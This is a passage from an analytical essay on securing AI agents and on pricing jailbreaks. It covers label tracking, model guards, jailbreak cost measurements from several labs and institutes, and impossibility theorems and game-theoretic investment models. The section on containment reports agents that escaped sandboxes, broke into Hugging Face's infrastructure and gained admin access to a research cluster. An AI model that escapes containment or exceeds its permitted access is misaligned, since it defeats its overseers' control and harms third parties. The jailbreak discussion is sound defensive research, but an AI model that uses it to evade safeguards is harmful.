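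People also struggle to write policies for conventional software, as Erlingsson found. But a developer can write one policy for a conventional program and reuse it for years, while an agent may need a new one every few minutes. Policies for agents therefore take much more work and are more likely to contain mistakes, but it is still possible to state them.

### Labels that spread

CaMeL's tracking of labels is a form of information flow control, which dates from the 1970s. It works well when a program handles values separately. If a program adds two numbers, for example, the result gets the labels of both, and other values keep their own.

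When a language model draws on several sources, nobody can yet tell reliably which source influenced which words. If an agent reads a confidential payroll file and a public web page and then writes a paragraph, the whole paragraph has to be labeled both confidential and untrusted. It then can't be sent outside the company or used to decide a payment. After the agent has read a few dozen sources, almost everything it produces carries every label, and a strict policy will block almost all of it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion.

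CaMeL delays the problem by storing values separately and sending the quarantined model only what each step needs. This doesn't help when the user asks for a summary of everything they received this week, because the summary has to combine the sources. The paper suggests researching ways to estimate how much each source influenced an output, for example by removing the source and checking whether the agent's actions change. Conventional systems also let an authorised person remove a label, but deciding when that is safe was difficult long before agents existed.

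### A model as the guard

When a developer can't write the policy, a second model can guard the agent by judging each action, but attackers will look for the 1% of requests that even a good guard gets wrong, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that nobody can prove such a guard correct, because nobody has an exact statement of what it should allow. Attackers can also design one text to fool both the agent and its guard.

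*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* tested a version of this in which two models checked the screen for fake pop-ups before the agent acted. Checkers told to look only for narrow kinds of attack missed other kinds, and broader instructions made them block too many legitimate pages. The checks raised the token overhead to 6.57 times the undefended agent's usage, and one attack that altered the screen's pixels still got past them.

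Ciphers also carry a tiny risk of failure, but cryptographers can calculate that risk from an explicit assumption. It is unclear what assumption would allow the same calculation for a language model. Christodorescu and colleagues think building provable defences on a probabilistic trusted base is "perhaps impossible". If they are right, the guard has to be ordinary code, and it can enforce only the policies that somebody manages to write down. Developers can still use a model as an additional check, as long as the system's security doesn't depend on it.

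### When the agent attacks its container

Some critics doubt that ordinary code can contain a sufficiently capable model, because the model might find and exploit weaknesses in the sandbox. A strong example came in July 2026 from agents that OpenAI was running in internal training and evaluation with some of the model's safeguards switched off. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents escaped their isolated environments, broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and datasets), and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

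*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the escape to failures to follow three of its principles. The network restrictions covered the agents' direct connections but not what a shared internal service could do for them, so mediation was incomplete. Agents in supposedly separate runs could communicate, which broke the rules on information flow. They could also use the service for much more than their work required, contrary to least privilege. The paper concludes that the containment was badly implemented, and that the incident doesn't show that containment is ineffective in general.

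This is a fair reading of one incident, but it can't settle the argument, because anyone can describe any escape afterwards as a fault in the implementation. Lampson's rule depends on how much it costs to build a container without such faults. The paper concedes that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services. The developer has to secure every service an agent can reach, and the agent can look for a gap for as long as it runs. As models improve, they will probably find gaps with less effort, which raises the probability of a loss even if the container stays the same.

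Explicit policies make it easier to recover from a failure. After an escape, engineers can identify which rule allowed each action, or which path avoided the monitor. They can then remove a permission knowing that, if the monitor works, everything it blocked before will stay blocked. Developers who retrain a model to resist one attack cannot be sure that it will still resist the attacks it resisted before. Removing a permission also prevents the agent from doing any legitimate work that depended on it.

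## Jailbreaks: measuring what an attack costs

A reference monitor can stop an AI agent from sending a payment, but it has little to check when the harm is in the text itself. A chatbot can explain how to make a nerve agent without opening a file or contacting a server. To prevent this, developers train the model to refuse, and many add classifiers that screen requests and replies. Attackers keep finding jailbreaks that get past both. By Lampson's standard for locks, these defenses fail only if a jailbreak costs the attacker less than it is worth to him, and researchers have seldom measured that cost.

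### Effort that a success rate hides

Most tests report an attack success rate after a fixed number of queries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that are asked for a defamatory article, one of which complies at once while the other refuses nine times first. After ten queries both have a success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as many queries to break. Queries also differ in the effort needed to produce them. An attacker may take one from a stock list or find it by a search that uses far more computing than the query itself.

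The team therefore measure effort by the number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. A model with N parameters needs about 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens. For a model with 8 billion parameters to write 250 tokens, that is:

2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 250 = 4 × 10¹², or 4 trillion operations

Attacks that use gradients need extra computation to calculate the gradients. The total computation also includes running any model that helps the attacker write requests, and a judge model that decides whether each answer is harmful.

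A *risk-compute curve* plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent on each. Suppose an attacker has ten requests, and every attempt costs 4 trillion operations. Two succeed at the first attempt, so the curve starts at 20% for 4 trillion. He then retries the other eight, and three of them succeed. The average is now:

(2 × 4 + 8 × 8) / 10 = 7.2 trillion operations, for a success rate of 50%

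The team call this second figure the "compute to 50% risk" and use it to compare models. If the attacks never reach 50% within the permitted attempts, they record the figure as infinite.

The tests covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and used two benchmarks, HarmBench (200 harmful requests) and JailbreakBench (100). The attacker had up to ten queries for each request. Gradient attacks need a copy of the model's parameters, as they do against image classifiers. In refinement attacks, a second language model rewrites a request after each refusal. Template attacks, the simplest, put the request into stock wordings.

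### Later training made Tulu 3 cheaper to attack

The developers of Tulu 3, a family of open models, released a version after each stage of training. The base model has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. These are the HarmBench results, with the compute to 50% risk in trillions of operations:

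| Stage | Gradient attack | Refinement attack | Template attack | Template success within ten queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | never reached | never reached | 52.4 | 50% |
| Preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 90% |

The model was hardest to attack after the first of the three later stages, but developers normally release the version from the last. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that resistance fell because the preference data contained few attacks and the final stage's rewards did little to reinforce refusals, but they tested neither explanation. Template attacks only just reached 50% on the version that scored 52.4, so a slightly more resistant model would have scored infinity.

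An attacker who can choose will use the attack that needs the least computation, so the template column matters most. All of Tulu 3's later training together less than tripled the computation a template attack needs, from 9.2 to 25.7 trillion operations. Success rates alone would understate how much the attacks differ. After preference training, gradient attacks succeeded on 52% of requests and templates on 67%, but gradient attacks needed about 13 times as much computation to reach 50%.

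This measure makes larger models look safer than they are. The largest of three Qwen2.5 models had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, and gradient attacks on it cost 20 times as much. Most of that increase is the expense of running a bigger model. Honest users pay that expense too, but they don't bear the extra work that a longer cryptographic key creates for attackers. Template attacks cost only 2.8 times as much on the largest model as on the smallest.

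Extra safety training had mixed effects. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained further to resist harmful requests. Template attacks took 24.5 trillion operations on it and 21.2 trillion on the original. Gradient attacks reached a 50% success rate on the SafeRL version, at 189 trillion operations, but never did on the original.

Its average also covers a wide range of costs. Template attacks on the safer version cost about five times as much for requests about harassment and bullying as for requests about cybercrime. On JailbreakBench, which divides harms differently, the spread was about threefold. The team suspect that the training data covered some harms much better than others. For someone who wants help breaking into a computer, the relevant cost is the one for cybercrime, not the average, and the loss he could cause is probably larger than a bully's.

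### A few cents per request

The operation counts need some caution. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads around 2,000 tokens at each attempt. By the paper's formula, judging one attempt takes 32 trillion operations, which exceeds three of the totals in the table. Either the stated length or the totals must be wrong.

Running times are a safer basis for converting effort into money. A gradient run over HarmBench's 200 requests took between 3 and 10 hours on one processor, or about 1 to 3 minutes per request. If such a processor rents for $1 an hour, each request costs between 1.5 and 5 cents. Template and refinement runs took at most an hour, so they cost at most half a cent per request.

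Suppose a new defence makes the most expensive of these attacks 20 times as costly, raising its price from 5 cents to $1. That would not deter an attacker who expects to gain $50 from the answer, even though the increase would look like a great success on a chart. Lampson's rule compares absolute amounts, so a defender has to know the price as well as the multiple.

These figures apply to small models running on the attacker's own hardware. Ehghaghi and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, or attacks adapted to a particular defence, which would probably lower the figures further. OpenAI has begun to report a measure closer to effort for its own models. In one test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model counts as robust to n attacks only if it withstands all of them, and OpenAI plots the result as n grows. The test still treats every attack as taking the same effort.

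### Expert hours

A company that hosts its model can keep the parameters private, so an attacker has to run a gradient search on another model and hope that the results transfer. When Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this with two open models, the attack worked on 15% of HarmBench requests, and more computation barely raised that rate. Against well-defended commercial systems, the scarce resource has been the time of people skilled at finding jailbreaks.

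The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, records how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that works across many harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons and similar misuse in the first system, and more than 7 hours in the second. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, the cost of finding one rose from about $33 to more than $1,400.

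That fortyfold increase compares two different jobs, because the expert found and applied a public attack on the first system but had to invent one for the second. The figures are good evidence that the second developer had closed off the known attacks, but they don't show that inventing an attack had become 40 times harder. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by then. It also reports that jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biology, the area where developers have put most of their effort.

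Figures from 2026 are no higher. According to The Decoder, the Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the Institute couldn't check the final version because of a configuration problem. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, citing OpenAI's documents, reports that the Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next model in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it fixed those attacks before release. These results concern cyber misuse, while the 2025 comparison concerned biology, so they don't establish a trend in either field.

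FAR.AI, a research non-profit, measured the cost of finding a universal attack, defined as one that succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one area, such as explosives or cyber attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) randomly combined mostly public techniques into 1,000 attacks and ran them on leading models from four companies. Finding a universal attack cost $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

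Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, 385 of the 500 combinations chosen by an experienced tester were universal, compared with 63 of 1,000 chosen at random, so the tester's success rate was about twelve times higher. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 231 of 500 and 18 of 1,000, a rate more than twenty times higher. The $58 figure also applies only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

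The $14,000 is even less of a market price. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies because running them at that scale would have cost too much. The Institute's experts had broken pre-release versions of GPT-5.6 within hours, and at $200 an hour a ten-hour search would cost $2,000. OpenAI had fixed those attacks before FAR.AI's test, but a skilled attacker could look for new ones. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute also announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may replace some of the expert's time with computing.

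A successful attack gives an upper bound on the cost of breaking a system, since a better method may cost less. Nobody can estimate the minimum cost the way cryptographers do for a cipher, so a buyer has to rely on how long capable people have tried and failed to break the system.

### Thousands of hours against one set of classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures of this kind. Its *constitutional classifiers* are safety classifiers trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of attempts by human testers. According to NeuronFeed, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on the attempts, with rewards of up to $15,000, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions.

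The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic's revised version raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Participants in a bounty programme still found one universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2026) describes the next version, which adds only about 1% to computing costs and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. It saves compute by running a lightweight check on all traffic and passing only suspicious exchanges to a more demanding one. In about 1,736 hours and some 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), reports that the vulnerability took 30 hours to discover.

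At $200 an hour, 30 hours cost $6,000, while 1,736 hours cost about $347,000. The larger figure better estimates what an attacker should expect to spend, because he doesn't know in advance whether he will be the one who succeeds. The estimate is still very uncertain. If discoveries come at random, finding one in 1,736 hours is consistent with a true average of about 310 to tens of thousands of hours per discovery. Anthropic also ran the tests on its own product, and the testers may not have included the most capable attackers.

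The fall in running costs matters a great deal under Lampson's rule. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on computing for a model, and a jailbreak could contribute to a disaster costing $1 billion. At 23.7% of that spending, the classifiers cost $23.7 million a year, so they are worth buying only if they reduce the yearly probability of the disaster by at least 2.37 percentage points. At 1%, a reduction of 0.1 points is enough. Wrongly refused requests also count against the classifiers, but they fell from about 3,800 per million harmless requests with the older version to about 500 with the newer one.

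A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse, which is another cost to the attacker. Anthropic found that some techniques reduced a model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74% to as low as 32%. An attacker who uses one of these techniques may receive instructions that don't work. But the loss isn't always this large. The UK AI Security Institute reports that the forbidden information it extracted with universal jailbreaks was nearly as accurate as that from a similar model without safeguards.

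### One discovery, many uses

A universal jailbreak works on every copy of the model and on most questions in its field, whereas opening one safe doesn't usually open another. The discoverer therefore pays for the search only once. Suppose the search takes seven hours and costs $1,400. If the jailbreak is used once, the search costs $1,400 per answer. If the discoverer and others use it 1,000 times, the search costs $1.40 per answer, plus the ordinary price of the queries.

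The Institute's ten-minute result is an example of this, because the expert only had to find and apply an attack that somebody else had discovered. The hours needed to discover an attack may therefore overstate the barrier for a newcomer, who can wait for an expert to publish one. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its own staff to develop a similar attack, so before publication those hours understate the barrier.

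A company that hosts its model can block an attack after discovering it, which limits reuse. If it does so after 50 uses, each use has cost $28. If nobody notices for a year, the cost per use may be negligible. Developers therefore gain from learning about jailbreaks early, and some pay for the information. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. An expert who could find one in 30 hours would earn more than $800 an hour, but has to weigh that against the chance of finding nothing.

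### Bans and identity checks

The testers' hours don't account for punishment, because people who attack a model with its developer's permission don't risk any. A criminal has to make his failed attempts on a service whose developer may be watching. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which the attacker tries to find a weak model before he makes enough noise for security staff to catch him. Developers can close his account or make the model refuse more of his requests, as OpenAI says it does for accounts it considers higher-risk.

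Anthropic's testers made about 114 attempts an hour, so a 30-hour search would take some 3,400 attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting the attacker's account closed, so that he loses about 34 accounts. If a new account costs him $1, the bans add only $34 to a search that already costs $6,000 in expert time. If the company checks identities, and a false or stolen one costs him $200, the bans add $6,800 and more than double the cost of the search. An identity check may also give the police a name, which brings back the deterrent Lampson thought most important.

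Bans also hurt honest customers. If a service has a million users who each send 100 harmless requests a month, and its classifiers wrongly refuse 0.05% of them, that makes 50,000 wrongful refusals a month. Closing an account after each refusal would lose the company many customers, so it will need several warning signs before it bans anyone, which gives a careful attacker more tries. Some users will also object to proving who they are before asking a chatbot about their health.

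The attacker can also take his request to another company, where his ban doesn't apply. A good lock helps a householder even if it only sends the burglar next door, but the victim of a jailbreak is usually neither the developer nor the user, and he is no better off if the help came from a competitor's model. FAR.AI spent $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, so spending $14,000 to jailbreak a rival model makes sense only for someone who needs an ability that Grok 4.5 lacks. The developer pays for stronger safeguards, but much of their benefit to the public depends on what its competitors do.

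### Models that anyone can download

With an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, the attacker needs neither an account nor a hosting company. The developer can't see his queries, so it can't ban him. The UK AI Security Institute reports that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and that users can switch off any additional monitoring. The developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. With no lock and no punishment, the attacker is limited only by the price of the hardware and by what the model knows.

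Some researchers are trying to use those limits as a safeguard by removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute found that this worked on open-weight models of proteins, with little effect on harmless uses. But fine-tuning may undo the protection. To do that, an attacker would have to supply suitable data and pay for the training, and researchers could measure that cost much as they measure the cost of a jailbreak.

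Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards are useful. In 2026 the Institute found that two leading open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, even perfect safeguards on a new closed model would keep its level of cyber ability from a determined criminal for only about half a year. The Institute calls such a delay an "adaptation buffer" because defenders can use the time to prepare. They could use the closed model to find and repair weaknesses before criminals can find them.

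## Finding and repairing failures: impossibility theorems and an investment model

Two recent papers seem to disagree about whether a developer who fixes each reported jailbreak can ever finish. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argues that some forbidden prompt will get past any finite set of guardrails. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that continued testing and repair can stop every attack on a system if three conditions hold. Machine learning security would differ in kind from classical security if Vassilev's limit meant that no amount of money could buy assurance and ordinary software had no such limit.

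### Gödel's theorem and guardrails

Vassilev, who also co-wrote NIST's taxonomy of attacks, builds on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, which established that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. He uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. He treats a guardrail as a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it receives a valid proof. The statement that defeats the checker concerns a prompt x and a number n:

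every program that outputs x is longer than n bits

The argument runs as follows:

1. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. A policy forbids infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding harmless words. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it found that prompt, and output it.
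3. The search program has to store n, which takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of it has a fixed length. If n is a million and the rest takes 10,000 bits, the whole program is about 10,020 bits long.
4. A program of 10,020 bits would then output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement when n is that large.

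The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to produce x, not whether x is harmful. A filter that blocks every prompt stops all the forbidden ones, so no theorem can show that a forbidden prompt gets past every filter. The difficulty is blocking forbidden prompts while letting harmless ones through, and the proof does not involve harmless ones.

The search in step 2 also has to pick out the forbidden prompts of each length. A program that could do this would already be a perfect filter, so the proof relies on a filter that, by its own conclusion, cannot exist. The search could go through all prompts instead, but then the result would have nothing to do with the policy.

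Vassilev offers a separate theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Part of its proof covers the case in which the statement about program length is false for every forbidden prompt. He counts the checker's failure to verify that statement as support for the theorem, but a checker should not verify a false statement. If the policy is definite and the number of prompts is finite, a list of the forbidden prompts would in principle be a perfect filter. Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits in a modern model's context window, but that is a practical limit, however extreme.

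Vassilev's examples of ambiguity are more persuasive than his theorem. Someone who asks how people break the encryption that banks use may want history, an academic discussion or instructions for an attack, and the words alone aren't enough to tell which. He advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and updating their policies, since his proof gives attackers no method for constructing one. In practice, he recommends much the same thing as Majumdar and Chavan.

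### Older impossibility results

Researchers proved sounder limits of this kind decades before today's chatbots. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a computer's permissions as a table. Each row stands for a user or running program, each column for something it might use, such as a file, and each cell lists the rights the first has over the second. Commands change the table. In one example, a program called Sam creates a file, becomes its owner, and gives another program, Joe, the right to run it.

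They asked whether any sequence of commands could give an untrusted party a right it should not have, and proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every possible set of commands. This is because a table that can keep growing can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will eventually stop.

Despite this result, a designer can still prove a particular system safe, as Harrison and colleagues pointed out. They gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where each command makes a single change, but conceded that such systems were not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this restricted case is to decide, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. According to *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, other researchers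 described a system in the same year as Harrison and colleagues' result whose safety can be decided in time proportional to its size.

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, reported that perfect defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems. Suppose a detector could always recognise a virus by examining its code. The counterexample in *Cure of Computer Viruses* is a program that runs the detector on itself, then infects other programs if the detector clears it and infects nothing if the detector calls it a virus, so the detector is wrong either way. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that defenders should aim for methods that work well in practice, which antivirus companies had already been selling for decades.

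Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies similar reasoning to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides whether to approve them. One such program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved. Watching the program would catch a violation, but no finite period of watching can prove that none will occur. If the program has a time limit, the gatekeeper can determine whether it is safe, but a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program for the full time.

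A gatekeeper can avoid most of this by approving only programs it can prove safe, which means rejecting some safe ones. Pérez-Acle notes that the Linux component eBPF already checks programs this way before they are added to the operating system's core. Hard cases also seem to be rare unless someone constructs them deliberately. He found that about 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones he could identify.

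Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, trace the undecidability of agent safety to the agents' tools. A language model does a bounded amount of computation for each token, but an agent can also write programs and run them on an ordinary computer, and no general method can predict what those programs will do. If developers limit the agent's context, the values it handles and its running time, and if they can recognise a dangerous program when the agent requests one, they can in principle decide whether the agent is safe. This may take far too long, because a tester who can only observe the agent's choices might have to try every possible context. Even if a context held only ten entries, each a digit from 0 to 9, there would be about ten billion contexts to try.

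None of this makes learned systems different in kind. An agent's undecidability comes from the ordinary computer it uses, and security engineers have worked under that limit since 1976. The theorems also concern perfect verdicts on every possible case, which Lampson's rule does not require. Learned systems are at a disadvantage mainly in specifying a policy, because Cohen could define a virus exactly and nobody has an equally exact definition of a harmful answer.

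### When testing and repair can finish

Majumdar and Chavan consider a list of N possible attacks, called the attack surface, and a defender who works in rounds. Their guarantee requires three conditions:

- *Persistent discovery.* In every round, testing has at least a fixed chance ε of finding each attack that still works. (This ε is a probability, unrelated to the ε of image attacks or of differential privacy.)
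- *Effective repair.* The defender fixes every attack he finds before the next round.
- *Retention.* Later updates never reopen an attack that the system already resists.

A given attack then survives each round with a probability of at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that any of the N attacks remains is at most N times that. Adding up these chances over all rounds gives a limit on how long the defender should expect to take:

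expected number of rounds ≤ N/ε

With 1,000 attacks and ε = 1%, the limit is 100,000 rounds. This is far too pessimistic because the sum includes "chances" much greater than one in the early rounds. Majumdar and Chavan also give a version that caps each chance at one, which lowers the limit to about 790 rounds.

The example still makes testing look easy because it assumes that each round initially finds ten of the 1,000 attacks on average. If each round tries one of the 1,000 at random, the defender needs about 7,500 rounds on average. Repairs that cover whole families of attacks greatly reduce the number of rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families, and fixing one member fixes its whole family, the average falls to about 29.

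A language model needs repairs of this kind because its attack surface is so large. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts. Only some of them are attacks, but nobody could fix even a tiny fraction of those attacks one at a time.

The guarantee weakens further if the surface keeps growing, as it does when developers lengthen the context window or give an agent new tools. Many-shot jailbreaking, for example, fills a long context with demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose the list of attacks is endless and the defender blocks one per round, in order. The defender will eventually block any given attack, but infinitely many remain open after every round, and an attacker needs only one of them to succeed.

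Majumdar and Chavan use this example to answer Vassilev, whose theorem they accept as stated. Every fixed defence may miss some attack, even if for each attack there is a later defence that stops it. On a finite surface, however, these two claims can conflict. If the defender finishes the list, his final defence stops every attack on it, so that defence can't belong to a class in which every defence misses a listed attack.

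### Repairs that come undone

Persistent discovery fails if testers never try the right kind of input. The cryptographic backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described are an extreme case, because a tester without the key has practically no chance of triggering one. Discovery can also fail if testing declines too quickly. If the chance of finding an attack is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, the defender will eventually find it. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the attack has a 50% chance of never being found. Both problems affect ordinary software too.

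Repair is harder for models, because blocking one prompt may leave its paraphrases working. But the guarantee doesn't require every repair to succeed. If each repair has a 50% chance of working, and failed repairs do no damage, the limit on the expected number of rounds only doubles.

Retention is the condition that learned systems break most clearly. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further fine-tuning disrupted a model's safety training. Even a small rate of loss prevents the defender from ever finishing. Suppose testing finds each open attack with a probability of 1% a round, as before, and each update reopens 0.1% of the repaired ones. The share of open attacks settles where new repairs balance the losses:

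open share = 0.1% / (0.1% + 1%) = 9.1%

On average, about 91 of the 1,000 attacks will be open, however long the defender keeps working. He can reduce that number by testing harder. If he had a 10% chance of finding each open attack in each round, the average would fall to about 10. Poor retention therefore makes assurance more expensive, but not impossible.

Programmers also reintroduce old bugs, and catch many of them by rerunning old tests after every change. Majumdar and Chavan propose the same practice for filters. The developer keeps a growing list of attacks that the filter must block and another of harmless prompts that it must allow, and rejects any update that fails on either list. Majumdar and Chavan built a small version using Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. These tests don't show whether the filter blocks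 attacks that aren't on the list. If a system's answers vary between attempts, a single successful retest isn't enough.

A developer can preserve earlier repairs with almost no effort by using an ordinary blocklist, because adding one entry doesn't remove another. But each entry is a narrow repair. Retraining can cover a whole family of attacks at once, though it may undo earlier repairs. A patch to conventional code is often both general and lasting.

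### From Lampson's rule to a game

A defender who can't finish still has to decide how much to spend. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb turned that decision into a formal model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), which Majumdar and Chavan summarise as a trade-off between spending and the expected loss from a breach. Let p(z) be the probability of a breach when a firm spends z, and let L be the loss. The firm chooses the z that minimises:

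z + p(z) × L

This is Lampson's rule with an adjustable amount of protection. The firm should keep spending as long as another dollar reduces its expected loss by more than a dollar. Suppose the firm with a 2% yearly chance of losing $200,000 can divide that probability by 1 + z/1,000 by spending z dollars a year. Its best budget is $1,000 a year, which halves the probability and lowers the total of spending and expected loss from $4,000 to $3,000 a year. A second $1,000 would reduce the expected loss by only $667.

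In this formula the probability depends only on what the firm spends. But an attacker can respond to a defence by working harder or giving up. Majumdar and Chavan include this response by using a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before choosing. (Ebel and Mitra had already applied such a game to security spending in 2024.) The defender and the attacker race to find the same weakness:

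- The defender finds and fixes it at a rate of m per day, if nobody has exploited it yet.
- The attacker chooses an amount of effort, a. Each unit costs him c_A in advance and adds r per day to the rate at which he finds the weakness.
- If the attacker wins, he gains v for each day of access, and the defender repairs the damage at a rate of μ per day. The access therefore lasts 1/μ days on average.

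The probability that the attacker wins is his share of the combined search rate:

p = ra / (ra + m)

His expected profit is:

(v/μ) × ra / (ra + m) − c_A × a

He adds effort until one more unit would bring in only as much as it costs. Setting the derivative of his profit to zero gives:

v × r × m / (μ × (ra + m)²) = c_A

Now write θ for v × r / c_A, which is large when access is valuable and searching is cheap and productive. Solving the equation gives ra + m = √(θm/μ). Since p equals 1 − m/(ra + m), the probability of a compromise is:

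p = 1 − √(mμ/θ)

If mμ ≥ θ, even the first bit of effort costs at least as much as it would bring in, so the attacker doesn't try.

### Deciding whether to deter

Suppose that access to a company's AI agent is worth $2,000 a day to an attacker. Each unit of effort costs him $200 and adds 0.1 a day to his search rate, so θ = 2,000 × 0.1 / 200 = 1. The company's discovery and repair rates are both 0.5 a day. The probability of a compromise is then:

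1 − √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1) = 0.5

The attacker buys five units of effort for $1,000 and expects to gain $2,000. A compromise costs the company $10,000 a day and lasts two days on average, so its expected loss is 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000.

The company could deter him completely by raising its discovery rate to 2 a day, since 2 × 0.5 = 1. Let κ be the price of raising the rate by one a day, and keep the repair rate fixed. The company wants the m that minimises:

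κ × (m − 0.5) + $20,000 × (1 − √(m/2))

Discovery saves less as the company buys more of it. At the current rate, extra discovery reduces the expected loss by $10,000 per unit, but just short of full deterrence it saves only $5,000 per unit. Full deterrence is therefore the best choice if κ is $5,000 or less. Between $5,000 and $10,000 the company should buy some extra discovery and accept that attacks will continue, and from $10,000 upwards it should buy none. The best choices at four prices are:

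| Price per unit (κ) | Best discovery rate per day | Extra spending | Chance of compromise | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | 2.00 | $6,000 | 0% | $0 | $6,000 |
| $6,000 | 1.39 | $5,333 | 16.7% | $3,333 | $8,667 |
| $8,000 | 0.78 | $2,250 | 37.5% | $7,500 | $9,750 |
| $12,000 | 0.50 | $0 | 50% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

At $6,000 a unit, full deterrence would cost $9,000. That is cheaper than doing nothing, but stopping short of deterrence is cheaper still.

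### How the attacker's response changes the probability

A company that ignored the attacker's response would undervalue deterrence. If the attacker kept buying five units of effort whatever the company did, raising the discovery rate to 2 a day would leave a 20% chance of compromise. But he can see that the attack is no longer profitable, so he gives up and the chance falls to zero.

The probability of compromise can also rise when the company has changed nothing. If a new tool halves the attacker's cost to $100 a unit, θ doubles and the probability goes from 50% to 65%. A company that relied on last year's figure would underestimate its risk. This is a practical danger because researchers are automating the search for jailbreaks.

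Counting attempted attacks can mislead the company too. Suppose it had started with a discovery rate of 0.125 a day. Raising the rate to 0.5 would make the attacker increase his effort from 3.75 units to 5, because he would have to search faster to beat the company. The company would see more attempts, even though the chance of compromise had fallen from 75% to 50%.

The game has no separate term for punishment, but the attacker's cost can include the expected penalty. If each extra unit of effort added $600 in expected punishment to the $200 he already pays, θ would fall to 0.25. The company's existing defences would then deter him without extra spending on discovery.

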